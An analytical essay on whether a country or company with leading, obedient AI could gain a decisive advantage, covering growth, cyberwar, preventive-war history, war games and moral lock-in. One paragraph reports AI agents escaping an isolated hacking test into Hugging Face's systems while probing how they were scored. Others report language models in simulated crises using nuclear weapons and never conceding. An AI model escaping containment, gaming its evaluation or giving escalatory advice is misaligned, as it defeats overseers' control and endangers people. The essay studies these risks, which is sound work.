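In Forethought's simple model, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and initially grows 6% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and grows 4%. The larger bloc's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and about 98% after 16.5. Under the formula, output becomes infinite shortly afterwards, so the formula must fail at some point, but the gap could become huge before then.

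The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it couldn't outgrow the rest of the world alone if other countries traded freely with one another, because together they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share to about 70% if it helped the United States as much as industrialisation helped Britain. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output. They would also need parts and machines from abroad, but a bloc that expected to grow extremely fast might accept being poorer for some months while it learned to make them.

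Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an obstacle, because others can copy what the leader has to invent. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots, and Germans would own those robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought considers this most likely if democratic allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the present controls on chips, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the economy. It concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-organised effort.

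A reader commenting on the copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the online forum LessWrong argues that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they may be too slow once an intelligence explosion has begun. The reader thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone if it had a large enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Those conditions matter a great deal because other governments would see what was happening. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis.

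A single company would find it harder to gain a decisive advantage. Forethought imagines one that acquires machines and buildings worth $1 trillion and tries to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion within nine months. Its capital would have to double every month. If it doubled once a year, as Forethought first estimated for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years. Forethought later added that progress might be faster if AI had already greatly improved its own software.

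Economic dominance wouldn't necessarily let the leader conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has survived beside economies many times its size, and Fearon thinks the same would hold if AGI widened the gap. But the leader might not need to conquer anyone. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of most of the solar system's energy could make its lead permanent without taking its rivals' territory. Those rivals might lose almost all say in humanity's future. They could threaten nuclear war to prevent this, but they would have to decide that a distant loss justified the risk.

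### Attack and defence in cyberspace

Cyberattacks offer a leader the quickest way to use its advantage, since an obedient AI could attack a rival's AI programme without waiting for factories to build weapons. Whether this would work depends partly on which flaws each side's AI finds. If both tend to find the same ones, a small lead could matter a lot. Suppose a country's networks contain 100 serious flaws and its own AI finds and repairs 90. An equally good attacking AI that finds the same 90 has no way in, but a slightly better one that finds those and five more has five ways in.

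A lead matters less if the two AIs miss different flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the defender finds 90. An equally good attacker that finds a random 90% of the flaws would, on average, find nine of the ten that the defender missed. If both sides improved until they found 99%, only about one usable flaw would remain. Better AI on both sides would then favor defense, as long as the defender installed repairs promptly. But hospitals and power stations often can't stop their machines to repair each flaw as soon as it is found, so an attacker may have time to use flaws that the defender already knows about.

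In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what was meant to be isolation. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. Nobody had ordered the attack, and Rendall and colleagues count it among their examples of rule-breaking AI, but an obedient AI with the same skills could presumably carry one out on its controller's orders.

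The incident shows that agents can reach targets their developers never meant them to reach. It provides much less evidence about whether they could permanently disable a rival government's AI programme. To do that, an attacker would have to destroy or corrupt every useful copy of the rival's models, including copies on disconnected drives, and then keep the rival from training new ones. The rival would still have its chips, buildings and researchers unless the attack also did physical damage.

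Experience from earlier conflicts suggests that lasting damage is hard to cause with cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* notes that there have been few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. Most of that experience comes from human hackers, who can't work on thousands of targets at once as AI agents can. But defenders can also use AI to search their own code for flaws, and in a contest between two rich countries, the defender may have about as much computing power as the attacker.

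Fearon thinks cyber skills could discourage war. If both sides can get into each other's military systems, neither can be confident that its own weapons will work, so starting a complicated operation becomes riskier. This depends on the two sides being about equally capable. If one side could fix all the flaws in its own systems and shut down the other's communications, it would have a strong incentive to use that advantage before the other side recovered.

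A temporary shutdown could also have a lasting effect if it came during an intelligence explosion. Suppose the leader were three months ahead and AI ability were doubling every month, so that the leader had eight times its rival's ability. If a cyberattack then stopped the rival's work for three months, the leader would have 64 times the rival's ability when the rival's computers came back on. The rival would have lost nothing it couldn't replace, but it might never catch up. However, it could still use its missiles against the leader's data centres during those three months.

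## Do leaders strike first out of fear? History, war games and simulations

A government that could disable a rival's AI programme might still decide not to. Governments have faced similar decisions many times, and they have generally attacked out of fear less often than one might expect from the game models. However, most of the weapons they feared took years to build, and few of the rivals they considered attacking could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

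### How often fear of an attack starts a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were mainly preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War that Israel began in 1967. Even in these cases the attackers had other reasons to fight. China, for example, did not want American troops stationed permanently on its border, whether or not they were about to invade.

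Reiter explains the small number mainly by political considerations. A government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies who are worth more than surprise. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Her chief of staff asked to bomb Syria first, but she refused, largely because she feared that the United States would not help a country that had started the war. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. The United States did send Israel weapons, though more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

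In Reiter's count, 3 of 67 wars, or about 4%, began because leaders feared an attack and struck first. To estimate how likely a frightened government is to attack, we would also need to know how often leaders expected an attack and waited. If leaders expected an attack ten times in all, they struck first 30% of the time. If they expected one 300 times, they struck first 1% of the time. Nobody has a complete list of the crises that ended without war. Reiter's count is strong evidence that mutual fear rarely causes wars, but weaker evidence that leaders can resist that fear when it is intense.

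AI could also weaken the restraint that held Meir back. Everyone would have known that Israel had bombed Syria, but the victim of a cyberattack on its data centres may not know whom to blame. A government might therefore hope to strike first without losing its allies.

Reiter's count excludes preventive wars, because their attackers did not expect to be attacked soon. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. For AI, the most useful cases are probably those in which one government watched another build nuclear weapons.

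### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and many Americans already saw the Soviet Union as an enemy. The US position in those years is the closest parallel to that of a government that has the only AGI and expects a rival to catch up.

Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against the bomb, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory,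 favoured attacking as soon as possible. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if he were ordered to.

President Harry Truman never ordered a first strike on the Soviet Union, partly because he had too few bombs. The United States had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In April 1947 Truman learned that none of the bombs was assembled. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

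American officials also thought they had more time than they did. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A leader who expects to be safe for four more years has little reason to start a war, so the mistaken estimate may have helped prevent one.

Many Americans also found preventive war repugnant, partly because they remembered Pearl Harbor. Truman told the public in 1950 that it was a weapon of dictators, not of democracies. It is hard to know how much this moral objection mattered, because the military arguments also favoured waiting. The objection would have faced a much harder test if a president had had a plan that was likely to work.

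The leader in AI might have such a plan sooner. Making more bombs required scarce materials and months of industrial work, but a government can copy an AI onto as many suitable chips as it has. A shortage like the one that limited Truman's choices for years might last only days. But Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power would still apply, a problem Truman did not face because his opponent had no nuclear weapons.

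The United States also tried to end the competition by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no member of the Security Council could use a veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and agree on controls afterward.

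Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Perhaps no plan could have succeeded, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and his spies had obtained the design of an American bomb.

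Aschenbrenner's offer to China would have a similar weakness, because China would have to stop while the coalition kept its superintelligence. Reversing the order, so that the coalition gave up its AI first, would be even harder than it was in 1946, because a government that promised to delete its most powerful AI could keep a copy on a drive that fits in a briefcase.

### Attacks on countries without nuclear weapons

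Governments have been more willing to attack weaker countries' nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. This was more likely if the two states had fought before, the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests were far apart.

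An American attack on a Chinese AI programme would meet all of these conditions. The two countries fought in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests often conflict. But China now has nuclear weapons, and the study can't show how far those weapons would deter an American president otherwise inclined to attack.

American leaders considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. In July 1963, President John F. Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power less than people feared, and that bombing would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they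 would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if his country struck China's nuclear sites. The American government did not want such a war, and the Soviet Union did not attack. China already had a few nuclear weapons, which must have made the decision riskier. In 1972 President Richard Nixon visited Beijing and began to treat China as a partner against the Soviet Union. Leaders who had expected a nuclear China to be intolerable were wrong, and they would not have learned this if they had started a preventive war.

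Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid in 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm plan, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit himself to a secret weapons programme. The new programme was harder to detect. The outcome was better for Israel in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in Syria and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it.

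The strikes on Iran had a less certain result. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. American bombers hit three of the main sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set Iran's programme back by one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

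In March 2026, during renewed fighting with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Governments now have a real example of an attack on a rival's data centres. American policy writers have also begun to discuss preventive strikes on Chinese data centres in case China comes close to AGI first.

These cases suggest that leaders attack more readily when the target cannot retaliate strongly. They also suggest that an attack may delay a programme only for a limited time and drive it into hiding. A delay of a year or two mattered little to Iraq, which could wait, but it would matter much more during an intelligence explosion.

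### The study closest to the question

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of history to AGI in a study that RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables they use:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

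These variables help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949. Its leaders expected a large shift in power, but not for several years. They had too few bombs to prevent it, an attack might have led to the loss of Western Europe, and many still hoped to avoid war altogether.

A leader in AI might judge each of these variables differently. The shift could be larger and much faster. A cyberattack might seem to carry little risk, particularly if it killed nobody, though it might also do too little damage. The last variable depends on what the rivals want and on what each expects of the other's future leaders. A government can affect some of the variables, for example by making an attack on its AI less likely to work, as Karl Mueller recommends in the Perry World House volume.

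Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios for how the pressure might lead to attacks, and conclude from them that war is unlikely, and more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. One plausible reason for the difference is that the leading government would already know what AGI can do. A government that is behind has to rely on a forecast, and its leaders may doubt that AGI is possible or that the rival is close. The leading government would also have AGI to help with the attack.

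The American nuclear monopoly is an obvious counterexample, since the United States had seen what its bombs could do and still let its only serious rival catch up. One case does not settle the matter, especially since the United States had so few weapons, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that a monopolist would attack.

A war that is unlikely in any given year can still be a serious danger. If the chance of war were 1% a year, it would be about 10% over a decade, and the war could involve two nuclear powers.

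According to the passage that Import AI quotes, preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The newsletter concludes that warning policymakers about the power of AGI may therefore make an attack more likely, but that saying nothing leaves governments unprepared.

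Silence would be a poor policy, since leaders who learned the truth suddenly might panic. Anyone who warns them could also explain how little is known about whether a lead would last. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking a great risk when they can't tell how large or close the danger is. The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 is an example of uncertainty discouraging an attack.

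### What people do in war games

War games let researchers put people in situations that have never happened. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulated crises involving advanced AI. RAND says participants play senior US officials who discuss a crisis and recommend a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

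The participants disagreed about what the danger was. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. People who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. They were also more interested in options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

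This agrees with Burdette and Demelash that beliefs are important. People made different recommendations in response to the same news because they had different ideas of what AGI could do. There is also a practical danger that a leader who thinks there is no time for the usual procedures will bypass the people who might have noticed a mistake.

A second scenario began with a massive cyberattack whose source the American government was struggling to identify. In *Infinite Potential*, a companion report on four runs of the exercise, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Retaliating against China for an attack by an AI that nobody controlled could start a war, while treating a Chinese attack as an accident could leave the country open to another.

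Obedient AI would let officials rule out an AI acting on its own as the source of an attack, but it might make choosing among the remaining suspects more dangerous. If an AI always does what its controller wants, a large attack must be somebody's decision. Officials would then be less willing to accept that it was an accident, even if the AI had misunderstood a careless order.

In an older exercise, Intelligence Rising, some players represented companies and others governments. By 2024 its organisers had run 43 games over four years. Players tried to accumulate researchers, data and computing power, and racing made their situation less stable. They often reached international agreements, but these did not always last. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and increased tension. Abecassis found that sabotage had much the same effect in his exercises.

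These games can't establish how likely a first strike is. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that war games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds and their mood on the day. If each group had a 20% chance of recommending an attack, there would still be about a 26% chance that none of six groups did. Games also bias players strongly towards action, because people who have given up a day to manage a crisis may not want to spend it waiting, and nobody dies if they choose badly.

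RAND's exercises are also of limited use for studying mutual fear, because all the players advise the American president and none plays an opponent who might fear what the Americans will do. The exercises can show what makes advisers favour aggressive measures, but not whether the other side's reaction would calm the crisis or make it worse.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers can run many more games if language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crises. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The two sides were rival superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

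Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what to actually do. They moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the model whose action it had changed.

The table shows the share of its games in which each model crossed two of the thresholds.

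| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column represents very few games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Schelling had this situation in mind, but a single game is little evidence of how often it would happen.

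The result most relevant to preventive war is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. When it was about to lose for good, it stopped acting cautiously, much like a declining government that attacks while it still can. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and were unprepared. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

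No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats also led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. If human leaders behaved like this, MAIM would be very dangerous, because it depends on governments being willing to stop when a rival threatens sabotage.

There are good reasons to think human leaders would act differently from the models. The games had winners and losers, so making a concession worsened a model's score, and the models had no population to protect. Human leaders have often backed down. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

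A different test produced much less violence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

The results differ partly because Payne counted the games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, while Jensen and colleagues measured the rate per decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found was 1.9%. At that rate, a model making 16 independent decisions would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26% of games, which is still far below the rates in the table. The choice of models can't explain the whole gap either, because both studies tested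 GPT-5.2. The setting seems to matter a great deal. A long contest with a hostile opponent may produce behaviour that a single question does not.

Some of the multiple-choice questions asked how strongly a state should intervene against another state's nuclear programme. A government would face a similar choice over a rival's AI. Each question included a sentence warning of a threat to the state's existence, yet the models chose strong intervention in at most 9% of their answers. Every model chose a middle option most of the time.

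The answers were unstable, however. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The available options also affected the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to some arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. A government can make such an offer, but the original questions allowed only cooperating or refusing.

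Both studies are most useful as a warning about AI advisers, because leaders may ask AI for advice long before they let it make decisions. Neither study shows how a president would behave. An obedient AI might try to help its controller and still give advice that was too aggressive. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If both governments consulted similar systems, each might receive the same bad advice at the same time.

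### Whether companies are different

The historical studies and Payne's simulation are about states. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes the AI race between two superpowers from the one among a handful of companies, and argues that neither is meaningfully regulated.

A company has less reason than a state to fear destruction. If it falls behind, its shareholders lose money, but its employees usually find other jobs. If a competitor attacks it, it can go to the police or the courts, and an executive who ordered the attack could go to prison. These protections are weaker between companies in countries hostile to each other, because each government may be unwilling to punish its own side.

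The protections could also fail if a company believed that its competitor's AI would soon be more powerful than the government. The threat of legal punishment offers little protection if the attacker may control the court by the time of the trial. The company would have no nuclear weapons to deter its rival, so it might be more tempted than a state to strike early.

A frightened company would be more likely to ask its government for help, as the company in the Two Moonshots exercise did. The government would have to decide how seriously to take the company's fears. The company would know more about the technology than the government did, but it would also profit from a large public programme to beat its competitors. In this way, a commercial rivalry could become a rivalry between states even if no official had wanted one.

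Companies with their own soldiers have behaved more like states. In 1623 the Dutch and English East India Companies were both trading spices on Ambon, an island in what is now Indonesia. The Dutch company suspected that the English and some Japanese soldiers were plotting to seize its fort. It tortured the suspects until they confessed, then executed ten of the Englishmen. Historians still disagree about whether there was a plot.

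## Can a decisive act leave the moral questions open?

Most of the leaders in these historical cases attacked or held back for the sake of their own country or company. A government with obedient AI might have a more generous motive. It could hope to end the danger with one limited act and then give humanity as much time as it needs to decide what kind of future it wants.

### Acting first and reflecting afterwards

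Yudkowsky has long distinguished AI that carries out limited tasks for its users from a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own understanding of what is good. A task-directed AI only has to do a particular job without causing a disaster, while a sovereign has to be right about nearly everything people value, including things they haven't thought of yet. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to get a sovereign right on the first attempt, so he would have the first builders use a task-directed AI to remove the danger and leave the sovereign until they could work without hurry.

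In one of his examples of a pivotal act, which involves no attack, an AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so they get about 190 years of working time each week. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes him explaining that such copies could spend decades or centuries on research that people would otherwise have to rush. A commenter on that essay adds that a delay of fixed length helps only if someone has a plan that will succeed within it, and prefers acts that allow as long a delay as people turn out to need.

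In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares argues that it would be wrong for the small group that carries out the decisive act to decide directly how the future goes. He thinks locking in our morals for all time would be a tragedy, just as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs. He wants the group to make the world safe, then hand the larger questions to some process that lets moral views keep improving. It should make no lasting decisions while it is still in a hurry. Soares would prefer a short reflection to Ord's long one if a short one were enough.

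He is fairly confident that this part would go well, because scientists have a good record with hard problems when they have time, and the alignment researchers he knows take moral humility for granted. He also thinks anyone competent and sane enough to solve alignment without killing everyone would probably be sensible enough to give up the power afterwards.

That last reason is weak if obedient AI is already available. The official who gives the order may have had no part in solving the problem, so we can't infer anything about his character from how hard it was to solve. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck urged the American government to demonstrate the atomic bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The government didn't take their advice.

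### What one government would have to decide

Suppose a government has the most capable AI in the world and fears that a ruthless controller will eventually have a similar one. It orders its AI to disable every rival project in one night and to keep disabling any that start again. It doesn't want to rule other countries, but it announces that nobody will build more powerful AI until humanity has had time to think. Before giving the order, or very soon afterwards, it has to make at least seven decisions.

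| Decision | Do major moral views agree? | Can people reverse it later? | Would a provisional answer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many deaths and how much risk of war to accept | Only in extreme cases | No | No |
| Whose consent counts | No | They can end the enforcement, but can't undo the strike | For the enforcement only |
| Which research to ban | Largely, on AI that could kill millions, but not on the rest | Mostly, though people may die waiting for cures | Yes, with regular reviews |
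| How much surveillance to allow | That it needs limits, but not where | Yes, if people can still organise against it | Yes, for a short term |
| Who shares the benefits | That everyone should get something, but not how much | Mostly | Yes, if it grants nothing permanent |
| Who commands the enforcing AI | Mostly, that nobody should do so unchecked, but not who should | Only while somebody can remove the commander | Only with a way to replace the commander |
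| When control ends | That it should end, but not when | People can extend it easily, but may be unable to restore it | Yes, if the procedure for ending it is fixed at the start |

Moral views diverge on how to weigh the deaths a strike might cause or prevent. Suppose the strike would kill 2,000 people and carry a 2% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million, for an expected toll of about 10 million. If the government holds back, there is a 5% chance that somebody eventually uses AI to kill all eight billion people alive, for an expected toll of 400 million. Someone who compares only these totals will favour the strike unless the 5% chance falls to about one in 800.

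Many people would find it monstrous to risk nuclear war over a danger that small. Those who believe people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others would object even to the 2,000 deaths, since the victims might include cleaners and electricians who had threatened nobody. The just war tradition usually requires an actual or imminent attack, and here there is none. But anyone who also counts the generations that might live after us would accept a much higher risk of war. The government can't satisfy all these people, and it can't try one answer and then reverse it.

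Consent raises a different problem, because the governments whose projects the AI will disable would refuse, and asking would give them time to hide their computers or attack first. The government that controls the AI could instead ask afterwards whether the enforcement should continue. That would be better than never asking, although countries that had just lost their AI might not feel free to answer honestly.

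The ban on research has to be broad enough to stop dangerous AI, but each extension also does some harm. About 60 million people die each year, and better AI might save some of them. The government could reduce this harm by using its own AI to look for cures and giving them away. The scope of the ban also affects one of the questions that reflection is supposed to answer: whether computer programs could have experiences that matter morally. A ban on creating programs that might have such experiences would leave the question open. If companies were free to create billions of them, people might later find that they had been mistreating most of the world's population, or that they had given votes to things that felt nothing.

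Surveillance is likely to become cheap enough that cost no longer limits it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman note that hardware with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell a hundredfold, which is within the range they give for a single decade, it would cost less than $900. Stopping the government from watching everyone would therefore require a law. The government could begin by inspecting only large data centres and chip factories, and extend inspections later if that proved too little.

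How to share the benefits is the easiest question to settle provisionally. The government could give every country medicine and cheap energy in the first year and let people argue about fairer shares in the second. It should avoid granting anything hard to take back, such as permanent ownership of land on other planets.

### A moral judgement, a theory of ethics and a lock-in

These decisions show that no government could carry out such an act without making moral judgements. Critics of the hopeful view sometimes treat this as enough to refute it, but it is only one of three claims that people easily confuse:

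- The act requires some moral judgement.
- The act requires a theory of ethics that says what is right in general and why.
- The act locks values in, so that later generations can't displace them.

The online essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* moves from the need for judgement to something close to the need for a theory. It discusses a standard example of a narrow task, asking an AI to make a strawberry without destroying the world. It argues that even this request is full of values, because the AI has to understand that it mustn't murder people to get the strawberry. If engineers could teach an AI that much, they could probably just tell it to build a utopia, and it would either know what they meant or help them work it out.

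Knowing that some things are forbidden takes much less moral understanding than knowing what would be best. A farmer who has no idea what a perfect society would be like can still grow strawberries without murdering anyone. An obedient AI can also check with its controller as it goes, so the controller can make the moral judgements one at a time.

People who disagree about general ethical principles often agree about what to do. In the late 1940s, when the United Nations was drafting a declaration of human rights, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. More than 190 countries have since joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons, without having to settle whether the ban rests on rights, religion or total human welfare.

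Agreement of this kind would cover parts of the ban and the sharing of benefits, but not the risk of war. The government would have to take a side on that, but people also take sides on matters of life and death without a theory. A parliament that raises the speed limit on motorways accepts some extra deaths in return for shorter journeys, and few of its members could name a general principle that makes the exchange acceptable. The voters who gain from faster roads are mostly the ones who bear the risk, and they can vote the change down, whereas much of the danger from the strike would fall on foreigners who had no say. That is a good reason to think the strike unjust, but it doesn't show that the government needs a complete theory of justice before it can act.

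People can revise a moral judgement after acting on it, even if the effects are permanent. Historians and philosophers still argue about whether Truman was right to bomb Hiroshima, and many Americans think he was wrong. Later generations could likewise condemn a first strike, compensate the families of the dead and forbid any government to launch another.

This answer fails if enough people are killed. A nuclear war that destroyed Russia and China would kill most of the people who might have spoken for Russian and Chinese traditions, and the survivors would reflect on the moral questions without them. So the government's 2% risk of war is also a risk of biasing the reflection it hopes to protect.

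One of Soares's readers argues that there are many ways to let values develop, and that choosing among them already favours some values over others. On this reader's view, people's moral views agree about familiar cases but diverge beyond them, and there is no neutral rule for choosing which to follow when they do. Another reader defends Soares, saying that he only wants to keep those who control the AI from favouring their own present values over everyone else's, including the values people might hold later. This reader expects people to converge on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. They may never agree on matters of taste, such as ice cream flavours, but each person can choose their own.

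The objection is right that no procedure is neutral. India and China have about 35% of the world's people but only about 1% of its governments, so a vote of all adults and a vote of all governments could give very different results. But some procedures are much easier to correct than others. A government that chose the wrong assembly could let people replace that assembly after ten years, and the new one could reconsider everything the first had decided. The government's choice would still have influenced the outcome, as most political choices do, but it wouldn't have made any other outcome impossible.

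### How a temporary ban could become permanent

Whether the act locks values in depends mostly on who commands the enforcing AI and when its control ends (the last two rows of the table). Finnveden and his co-authors say that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in when it was really uncertain beforehand and much less so afterwards. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

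Their argument has three steps. First, computers could preserve a detailed record of an institution's values, including whole artificial minds that could be asked about new cases. Error correction and copies in many different places would protect the record against accidents. Second, AI could carry out the institution's work without drifting from those values. If a system began to behave oddly, others could compare it with a fresh copy of the original and reset it. Third, if the institution had no serious military or economic rival, nobody on Earth would be strong enough to overthrow it.

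They compare this with the reasons governments have fallen in the past. Foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technology changed what people believed, and soldiers or citizens rebelled. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. AI might remove several of these causes. The death of leaders may matter less than one would expect. They cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If so, enemies at home and abroad have been the main limits on tyrants, and a monopoly on obedient AI would weaken those limits most.

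The government in the worked case would build much of this machinery. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution might have to prevent only three things: weapons of mass destruction in other hands, a competitor of similar strength, and unauthorised settlement of space, where a rival could grow out of reach. The government needs to stop rival AI projects from the first day, and would probably want to prevent the other two threats as well. A temporary ban and a permanent regime could therefore use the same data centres, inspectors and drones under different orders.

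They note that an institution can be impossible to overthrow and still possible to change. It might change only through a vote, or in response to the results of moral reflection. The government could thus aim for a ban that nobody can break by force but that people can lift by an agreed procedure. They think some stability of this kind may be necessary to stop anyone else from locking in something worse. They argue only that lasting institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

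Such a procedure is hard to write. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* mentions three ways the ban might end: it could expire after a fixed period such as a century, some person or group could have the authority to lift it, or it could end once humanity met some test of readiness. But a fixed period may end before anyone is ready, whoever has the authority to lift the ban can also decline to, and somebody has to judge whether humanity has passed the test. The safest arrangement may be to have the ban lapse unless several independent bodies renew it, so that inaction ends the government's control instead of prolonging it. However, the ban might then lapse because of an unrelated dispute between those bodies.

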